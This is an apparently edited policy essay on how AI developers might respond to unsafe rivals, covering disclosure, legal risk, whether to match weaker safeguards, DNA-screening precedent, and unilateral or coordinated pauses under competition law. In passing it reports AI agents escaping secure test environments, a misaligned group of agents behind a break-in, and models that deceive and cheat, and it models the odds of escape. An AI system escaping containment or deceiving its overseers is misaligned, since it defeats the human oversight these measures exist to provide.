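A developer that uses the last method has to show that the harmless failure and the dangerous one have the same cause, because a filter that misses rude limericks may still catch requests for nerve agents.

If the developer keeps the prompts secret, readers may suspect that it changed them later to suit its argument. It can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from a well-made hash to the contents of a long document. When the developer later shows the file to an evaluator, the evaluator can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The evaluator still has to judge whether the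 test was fair.

Researchers can also share the withheld material selectively. When the Microsoft team published its work on DNA-screening software, it left the sensitive data with IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation that decides which researchers may see it. AI developers could store dangerous prompts the same way, so a qualified sceptic could check an accusation without the prompts appearing online.

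### Legal limits

A company that criticises a competitor in public can face three main kinds of lawsuit. The rules differ by country, and the examples here are mostly American.

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. American law protects opinions unless they imply false facts. Marks took little legal risk when he called xAI's conduct reckless, because he was giving his opinion of a fact that anyone could check. "This company hides its test results because they are terrible" would be riskier, because it implies that the speaker knows the results. In the United States, a well-known company would probably also have to prove that its critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. In England, the critic normally has to prove that a statement of fact is true, but a company that sues must first show that the statement caused or was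 likely to cause it serious financial loss.

Product disparagement is a false statement about the quality of a company's goods. To win a lawsuit, the company usually has to prove that the statement was false, that the critic knew this or was reckless about it, and that the statement cost the company money. In 1970, *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued, and a trial court found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court still ruled against Bose in 1984, because the magazine's description was inaccurate but not knowingly or recklessly false.

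A false advertising suit is the greatest danger for an AI developer that goes public, because the federal Lanham Act lets competitors sue without proving that anyone lied deliberately. The Act covers misleading statements as well as false ones. A developer that tells customers a rival's model failed 30% of its safety tests, without mentioning that its own model failed 28%, could be liable even though the 30% figure is accurate. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the rival can win by showing that the tests don't prove it.

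The law applies to commercial advertising or promotion, so whether it covers a warning depends partly on the audience. It almost certainly covers a sales presentation but is very unlikely to cover evidence given to Congress. California lets courts quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to silence public debate, but this protection doesn't cover many of the factual claims a company makes about a competitor's products to win customers. A developer that wants its warning to look like a safety notice should keep it off its sales pages and leave out any offer to help customers switch.

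### Showing the method and the motive

Openness can help with both the legal risk and the suspicion of self-interest, as a dispute between two drug companies shows. ONY and Chiesi sold competing drugs that help premature babies breathe. Chiesi paid for a study that found a higher death rate among babies who had received ONY's drug. The researchers published it in a scientific journal, described their data and methods, and disclosed Chiesi's funding. ONY sued, arguing among other things that the researchers had left out important data. In 2013, a federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case. It held that researchers' conclusions on an unsettled scientific question are not false advertising if the data isn't fraudulent and the researchers describe it and their methods accurately.

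The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, and a company blog post may get less protection than a scientific journal article. But an AI developer can follow the same approach by publishing the test details and disclosures of interest it would give a regulator, except for any dangerous prompts and answers. It should also publish the rival's full response, or say that the rival didn't reply, and disclose whether it is lobbying for a law that would hurt the rival.

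Amodei could have done most of this in February 2025 without revealing any dangerous questions. He could have named the DeepSeek model and given its refusal rate next to Claude's. If the results had resembled those from September, his claim would have been less dramatic, because listeners would have heard that Claude answered about half of the questions. The claim would also have been harder for DeepSeek to dismiss.

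## Should it lower its own safeguards to keep up?

A developer may warn a rival, report it and criticise it publicly, and still lose customers to the rival's unsafe model. Its managers will then ask why they should keep paying for safeguards that the rival does without. They could weaken a misuse filter, shorten pre-release tests or monitor agents less closely. There are serious arguments for matching the rival in this way, but they apply to fewer kinds of harm than the managers might expect.

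### The case for matching

If a fraudster can get convincing scam emails from a model that anyone can download, another developer's filter prevents little fraud by blocking them. The developer still has to run the filter on every request, and it will block some honest customers by mistake, such as a bank that wants fake scam emails to train its staff. If the bank moves to the rival's product, the safeguard has cost the developer money and sent a customer to a less careful company.

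Revenue pays for researchers and computing power, so if a careful company keeps losing customers over several years, careless ones may build the most powerful models. The careful company would also have less money for safety research and less influence over laws and industry standards.

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, it also worried that the developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told *TIME* it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

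The need to keep up is a better argument against a long pause, or against a safeguard that one company can't afford, than against a filter that is already running. Anthropic found that it could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards, a tier aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, alone and at reasonable cost. It doubted it could do the same with higher tiers. In its current policy, Anthropic therefore promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. These protections include filters, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and controls on which trusted customers are exempt from the filters.

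Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can also attract customers, partners and staff, and that a careful company may be better prepared for new laws. A developer that blames its filter for lost customers should check whether it is right, for instance by counting how many of them had a request mistakenly refused in the month before they left. If many had, a more accurate filter might bring them back without helping the fraudsters.

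### Misuse

The case for matching assumes that anyone the filter stops will get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for this. If a developer lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, total misuse stays the same only if bad actors:

- know about the rival's weaker model;
- can switch to it easily;
- gain nothing from using the two models together.

Some would-be criminals have probably heard of only one or two chatbots. If the best-known company removes its filter, it offers help to people who would never have found the competitor's model. Switching between two websites is usually easy, but running a downloaded model can take technical skill and expensive hardware.

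Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a month ask the developer's model for help with a serious crime, and its filter blocks 900 of them. If 40% of those 900 then get help from the rival's model, that is 360 people, and with the 100 who got past the filter, 460 get help in total. Without the filter, all 1,000 would. The filter therefore keeps 540 people a month from getting help, even though an equally capable model without one is on the market.

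Williams and colleagues think the last condition is the least likely to hold. One model might be better at chemistry and another at finding suppliers, so a poisoner with unrestricted access to both could do more than with either alone. In that case, lowering the second model's safeguards creates a danger that the first did not pose by itself.

One company's filter does little to stop experienced criminals, who are the most likely to know about models with weak safeguards and to be able to run them. It does more to stop amateurs, which matters for biological weapons because one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

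### Accidents

Harm from accidents depends on how many people use an unsafe product, and the developer's own accidents would add to its rival's. If the rival's chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice about a medicine, that doesn't protect another patient from getting dangerous advice from the developer's chatbot.

Suppose a rival has 200 million users and its model causes one serious harm a year for every million of them. The developer has 300 million users and better safeguards, so its model causes only 0.2 harms per million. These numbers are invented, but they show what matching would do:

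| Developer's choice | Rival's harms | Developer's harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its safeguards (0.2 per million) | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| Weaken them partly (0.6 per million) | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Match the rival (1 per million) | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Matching the rival nearly doubles the total, although the rival's model is no more dangerous than before.

Keeping its safeguards would cause less harm than matching the rival, even if they drove many users to switch. Each million users who switch adds 0.8 harms a year, so losing 50 million would raise the total from 260 to 300, still far below the 500 expected if the developer matched the rival. The total would reach 500 only if all 300 million left. Winning users back by matching the rival wouldn't reduce the harm either, because both models would then be equally dangerous.

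The developer could still argue that the extra revenue would prevent harm later, perhaps by funding research that makes every company's models safer. That is possible, but the research would have to prevent more than 240 serious harms a year to outweigh those that matching adds. The harms from matching would start at once and be fairly predictable, while the benefits would depend on how the company spent the money and whether the research succeeded.

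### Loss of control

The argument for matching is weaker still when the danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

If the developer's safeguards had kept its own system's chance down to 0.1%, the combined chance would have been about 1.1%. Removing those safeguards to match the rival would have nearly doubled it.

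The two chances may not be independent, because companies train their models in similar ways. If both systems have the same hidden flaw, the chance that at least one escapes is lower than 1.99%, but the chance that both escape is higher. Williams and colleagues worry in particular about both escaping, since the systems might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

If a rival's system were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, a 1% risk from the developer's own system would hardly change the total risk. But the developer wouldn't stop the rival by weakening its own safeguards, unless it could use the resulting AI for defence. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed for loosening safeguards in that kind of emergency, but only in consultation with governments.

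### How small reductions add up

A company that weakens a safeguard usually does so in small steps and compares each step with the current level of risk. Suppose each step raises the total risk by 5%. After ten steps, the total has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. The steps can come from different companies. Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog that fails to notice its water heating up, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". A developer can guard against this by comparing the risk after every change with the risk on a fixed date.

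In other industries, companies are more likely to have to compare themselves with the best. One principle of European transport regulation is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A promise to stay slightly safer than the worst company doesn't prevent a decline in safeguards, because that company may get worse or an even less safe one may appear. Suppose each company that reaches the frontier has an independent 10% chance of releasing a model with almost no safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is about 41% with five companies and about 79% with fifteen, even though the average company is no more careless.

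Safeguards can fall even if every company is honest and trying to be the safest. Suppose two developers' filters both block 95% of dangerous requests, but each developer sees only part of the other's protection and underestimates it by five percentage points. The first thinks the second blocks 90%, so it lowers its own rate to 91% and believes it is still ahead. The second then thinks the first blocks 86%, and lowers its own rate to 87%. The first responds by going down to 83%.

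### How the developers answer these objections

OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would still stay more protective than the rival. This check would stop the spiral in the last example if OpenAI could measure the rival's filter accurately, but outsiders rarely can. Williams and colleagues note that companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would make these comparisons.

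Staying more protective than the rival is also a weak limit on its own. In the accident example, the developer could let its rate rise from 0.2 to 0.9 harms per million and still be safer than its rival, but total harms would rise from 260 to 470. OpenAI's other main condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, would do more to prevent this.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure. It promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the industry's total is limited. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must keep to that description or report the change. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. These rules make it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly. But each report covers changes since the previous one, so readers may need to compare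 several reports to notice a gradual weakening of safeguards.

A defence of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people should judge a change to a safety policy on its merits rather than assume it is bad. Otherwise companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will keep rules that don't work. This is a fair point about a single revision but a weaker answer to the worry about gradual erosion, because ten changes can each look reasonable and still add up to a bad result.

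A developer can have good reasons to remove a safeguard. For example, its filter might block questions that any chemistry textbook answers, and stop nobody from doing harm. That reason would hold even if the rival had never released its model. If the developer removes a safeguard only because the rival does without it, the developer is matching the rival rather than correcting a mistake.

### Liability for removing a safeguard

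Removing a safeguard can also make a developer easier to sue. Suppose a developer installs a filter in March because its tests show its model gives dangerous medical advice. It removes the filter in September because a rival has none, and in October the model's advice injures a patient. The developer would struggle to claim that the injury was unforeseeable, because its records from March describe the danger.

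The developer's lawyers might argue that the patient would have got the same advice from the rival's model. Williams and colleagues compare this defence to one that mine owners might use. In their example, a worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that protecting the worker in its mine would have made no difference, because the other four would still have made him ill. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Every owner could avoid liability under that test, but some courts would set it aside and hold each owner liable.

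Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, and the rules vary between jurisdictions. The comparison also fits best when several models contribute to one victim's injury, such as when people use more than one to make fake sexual images of her. Still, a company that relies on marginal risk should know that a court may not excuse it because other companies did the same.

The legal risk also gives companies a reason to stay silent. OpenAI's framework requires it to announce when it lowers its safeguards because of a rival, and an injured customer's lawyer could use the announcement as evidence. A developer might therefore prefer to weaken a safeguard without explaining why, or to avoid writing down the danger. Regulators could reduce this temptation by requiring every developer to record the risks it finds and the safeguards it removes.

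### How DNA companies dealt with careless competitors

Companies that make DNA to order have faced this choice for about twenty years. Someone with enough skill could use certain DNA sequences to build a dangerous virus, so careful companies compare orders with databases of known threats. If an order matches, they investigate the customer before deciding whether to fill it. For most of this time, no national law required screening, and competitors could save money by skipping it.

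In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. Several DNA companies were already working on common rules for screening orders, but screening was expensive. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that human experts had to examine suspicious orders, and the falling price of DNA left less money to pay them.

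In 2009 the gene synthesis industry came close to adopting a weaker standard. One group of companies had nearly finished a code that required expert review when two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed screening orders automatically against a continually updated list of dangerous sequences, without human experts. This was faster and cheaper but would miss more, and critics said it was worse than what many companies were already doing. The two companies withdrew the proposal by September. In November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules included expert review.

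The founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium together dominated their market, an advantage that AI developers lack. The consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put their share at about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, later gave the same figure for the members' market share and estimated that about one in five orders probably went unscreened. That estimate is rough, because some companies outside the consortium also screen orders and market share isn't the same as share of orders.

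Most DNA companies are much smaller. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. In many countries, this is because governments haven't yet addressed the issue, not because companies oppose screening. So the large companies may screen most of the world's synthetic DNA, but a determined buyer still has hundreds of other sellers to try.

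Estimates of the cost of screening DNA orders differ. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University calls the cost modest, but says the market still favours companies that avoid it. Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly to operate, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A company that doesn't screen may win those orders.

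The burden also grows as DNA gets cheaper. A $5 check would add 1% to the price of a $500 order but 10% to that of a $50 one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* says free screening tools have significantly reduced the cost of following the rules, although a company still needs someone to investigate the matches.

### Did the careful companies give up?

The consortium's members don't appear to have dropped screening to match cheaper competitors. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, cited by Epstein and colleagues, found pervasive voluntary compliance with the US government's guidance. The consortium also tightened its rules in 2017, when members agreed to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. In 2020 it recommended screening large mixtures of short DNA strands as well.

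The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the American gene synthesis companies that lead in safety also have the largest market shares. This is evidence against the claim that a careful company must lose, though it doesn't prove that safety won these companies customers, since large companies can also afford screening more easily.

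It would have been a mistake for a DNA company to call its screening pointless on the grounds that a terrorist would buy elsewhere, and the three conditions for misuse help to explain why. A buyer may not know which companies fail to screen, and each attempt to find out risks a report to the police. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) lists preserving this uncertainty as one of its goals for 2030. A buyer could also split a dangerous sequence between several companies, which may become easier with each company that stops screening.

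The precedent is encouraging, but AI developers are under more pressure. A DNA company that skips screening gains an order, while an AI company that skips safety work might gain a lasting technical lead. AI safeguards can also cost more. OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face incident added about 20% to its computing costs. The DNA case is therefore most relevant to affordable misuse filters. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company could withstand delaying its best model for a year.

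### Asking governments to bind everyone

Many DNA companies have kept their standards and asked governments to impose them on competitors. The United States has partly done so. In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered those rules replaced within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

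NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that a federal standards agency has checked. They must also verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

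The policy doesn't cover buyers who use only private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to privately funded buyers can therefore still save money by not screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, but neither had become law by mid-November.

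The European Union may go further. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes a proposed Biotech Act that would require screening by every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Violators could be fined up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. The EU probably won't adopt the law before 2027, so European companies that screen in 2026 still have to compete with some that don't. Britain has published detailed guidance, but it is voluntary.

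A rule in one large market can affect companies elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Foreign companies would have to meet American standards to sell to them, and Mehta and Hopkins think that rules covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. They also warn that large companies can more easily afford to comply and might benefit at the expense of small ones. The American Enterprise Institute is largely unpersuaded by this worry, because the market has many competitors and screening tools are cheap.

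AI companies have supported the DNA industry's request. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June alongside leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter, which called for a legal duty to screen orders. This duty would protect careful DNA companies from being undercut. AI developers could ask for similar rules on misuse filters, and keep their own filters running while legislators decide.

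## Should it pause, alone or with others?

A developer can also respond to an unsafe rival by pausing some of its own work. It can do this unilaterally, without any promise that others will follow, or in coordination with other developers who stop the same activity under a shared rule. Neither kind of pause shuts down a rival's system that people are already using. A pause mainly affects future systems, and its effect depends on which activity stops.

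### What a developer can pause

A release pause, in which the developer withholds a finished model from customers, makes most sense when that model may share the rival's fault. If a rival's agents have started breaking into other companies' networks and the developer has built a similar agent, a month of extra testing could keep the new agent from doing the same. But the pause doesn't make the rival's customers safer, and some of the developer's customers may switch to the unsafe product.

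A release pause also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A training pause stops the developer from making a more capable model at all. It can't repair the rival's system, but it prevents the developer from responding to one dangerous system with a stronger one. It also frees engineers and computers, which the developer could use to test the rival's public model or fix the software that its agents are attacking.

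A developer can also pause its use of AI to build the next AI. It can still train and sell a new model, but for a set time it does not use that model for research on more capable successors. This gives people time to study each model before it helps build another. This kind of pause has the least effect on a rival's existing system, though it would help if the rival adopted the same rule and stopped using that system to build something worse.

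### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken or would take all three kinds of step, although in February it had dropped its implied promise to pause.

According to an account quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for those models. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring and controls.

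Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

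Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this period at 60 to 90 days. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

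In September, Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

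Amodei still opposes a complete halt. In his November essay, he argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. However, Nolan mentions that rumours of a code-breaking discovery at the company had circulated over the weekend, and these may have affected the price.

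### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tried to estimate how long these steps would delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of only two to three days for the training delay, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from a computer model in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The pause stops one training run, but research continues, so a pause of several weeks can delay the resulting AI by only days. Suppose, as an invented example, that a training run starting in mid-November would take 100 days. During a 42-day delay, researchers find a way to train an equally capable model in 60 days. The model is ready after 102 days, only two days late. The AI Futures calculation is more complicated and depends on many uncertain assumptions,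 and the median is the middle of a range of results.

This estimate covers only part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the company spends the six weeks securing its files against theft, the next model will be harder to steal even if it arrives almost on schedule.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies again after each important new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

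In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

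Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows to 85 when he needs to stop. He assumed, optimistically, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the capability that worries him, in which case waiting 14 days each time would add up to 84 days.

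### The case for a longer halt

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He wants the United States to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. A pause would also show China that the Americans were serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing the race, while their government tried to slow China down.

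Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long safety research will take. If one or two more years would be enough, the United States might be able to slow down alone and stay ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping the researchers. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless sees some value in starting with American rules. Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models and may steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would also slow them down. This weakens the objection that China gains a month for every month of an American pause, though it doesn't show how much smaller the gain would be.

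They also disagree about what governments should limit. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, but would rather governments block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards haven't kept up. He thinks this would reward companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Researchers can't yet measure safety well, so officials deciding whether to block a model would have to make judgements that companies could dispute. A limit on computing power is easier to define, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

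### Pausing alone

Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can pause without promising to stay paused. Irving proposes that a leading company halt its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and move the staff to alignment and product work. The company would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. This is Irving's reply to the objection that careless rivals will overtake a developer that pauses alone.

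The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If it had a three-month lead, it could stop for two months and still be ahead when it resumed. A company that was behind would take a bigger risk, and its pause would probably put less pressure on the leader.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against unilateral pauses in *Against SURA*. Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. His own plan requires a similar judgement when the company decides whether anyone has followed, but by then the company has already paused, and its rivals can see that its offer was real.

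A careful company would also keep some influence if it fell behind. Amodei argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by attracting staff and customers who care about safety, and he concedes that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason not to race for first place, since racing also pushes others to build superintelligence sooner.

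### OpenAI's position

On 26 September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing its own training for the second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. For a longer slowdown, OpenAI wants limits that apply to everyone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes the shared measure he has in mind as perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A score of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. More capable models usually have lower scores. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

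According to Mills, Sam Altman called the proposal OpenAI's most important publication in a while. An OpenAI spokesperson also told her that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Pachocki acknowledged several problems with the measure. Companies can't easily compare their scores, and a score doesn't show whether a model can do anything dangerous. The limit also wouldn't cover improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

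Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but think other limits are better. They worry that companies could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary English text badly whenever a "z" came up, which would raise its perplexity and might keep it within the limit.

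### How a coordinated pause would run

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, designed a scheme in which a failed safety test leads several developers to stop:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. The other developers receive a notice and pause related work.
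4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The scheme can take several forms, which differ in who verifies it. Companies might pause voluntarily under public pressure, in which case outsiders would depend largely on what the companies disclosed. They might make an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor, who would test every company's models and tell the others if one failed. Or a law might require the tests and the pause, and a government agency could enforce them. Under any of these arrangements, embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, since they can see whether a training run has stopped.

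This scheme would apply to a rival's deployed system only if the rival had joined or the law covered it. Even then, a rival that ran a weak test and passed would not trigger a pause. Developers could partly close this gap by letting an independent evaluator's test of a public model trigger one. They would also have to decide whether pausing includes withdrawing a model from customers, which research restrictions alone would not require.

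Incidents should probably count as triggers too. If a rule had required OpenAI to notify other developers when it first saw its models escaping their tests, Anthropic might have searched its own records weeks earlier.

A scheme that pauses every developer will sometimes do so because of a false alarm. If five developers each tested four safe models a year, and each test had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless pause that year would be about 33%. As with accusations, a second opinion would help. The developer of the suspect model could pause at once, while the others kept working for a few days until someone else had repeated the test.

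A sensible threshold for resuming would depend on how widely the developer planned to deploy the model, as well as on its test results. If a repaired agent doesn't escape in any of 1,000 test runs, the developer can be 95% confident that it escapes in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. If customers start 100,000 runs a week, that still allows for up to about 300 escapes a week. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use.

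In July, 1,224 AI company employees signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for this kind of coordination. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparation and did not call for an immediate change of pace.

### Why competition law gets in the way

Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a particular obstacle to their scheme. In the United States, the main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court looking at a coordinated pause would consider these questions:

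1. Was there an agreement? A company may decide alone to delay a product, and another may decide to copy it. The trouble starts when they promise each other to hold back. A court can infer such a promise from messages and meetings even if nobody signed anything.
2. What did it restrict? If five bakeries agree to bake less bread, courts normally condemn the agreement without asking whether the bakers had a good reason. Courts are more patient with agreements that might help competition, such as a shared technical standard, and weigh the benefits against the harm.
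3. Does safety justify it? A society of American engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because companies can't decide for themselves that competition is bad for their customers.
4. Who can bring a case? The Department of Justice, state attorneys general and injured customers can all sue, and customers who win can usually collect three times their losses.

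A promise not to release any model above a certain level before 2028 would look a lot like the bakers' agreement. A common rule that companies should test for escapes before release has a better chance, because each company can launch as soon as its model passes.

Regulators have already acted against car makers over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the American government sued the largest domestic car makers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers who agreed to pause would be holding back something they thought dangerous, rather than something that would make their products cleaner. That difference matters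 morally, but they would still be rivals agreeing to stop improving their products, and a judge may not want to rely on their own account of why.

Some contacts between rivals are legally safer than others. AI developers can usually share jailbreaks, test methods and details of past faults, as Frontier Model Forum members do. A company can announce a pause it decided on by itself. Companies can also jointly ask the government to impose a pause on all of them, since American law broadly protects requests to government. Companies should be much more careful about exchanging future launch dates, training schedules or spending plans.

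Irving's conditional pause is legally strongest when a company decides on it alone. But if the company announces that it will stay stopped only as long as named rivals also stop, the announcement starts to look like an offer, and the rivals' replies like an acceptance. The company could reduce this risk by setting its own review date and publishing its safety reasons for continuing or ending the pause.

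### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

According to the lawsuit, the companies largely coordinated on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay that day, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The lawsuit also cites the July open letter, whose signatories mentioned the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

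The public statements show that several leaders liked the idea of a slowdown. They are weaker evidence of an agreement, because none of the reported remarks commits a company to delaying a particular model or sets a common date. Private messages with those details would strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and in September he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI didn't need a waiver to test Claude with Anthropic's permission in 2025, but it might need one to agree with Anthropic on a limit for the next generation of models.

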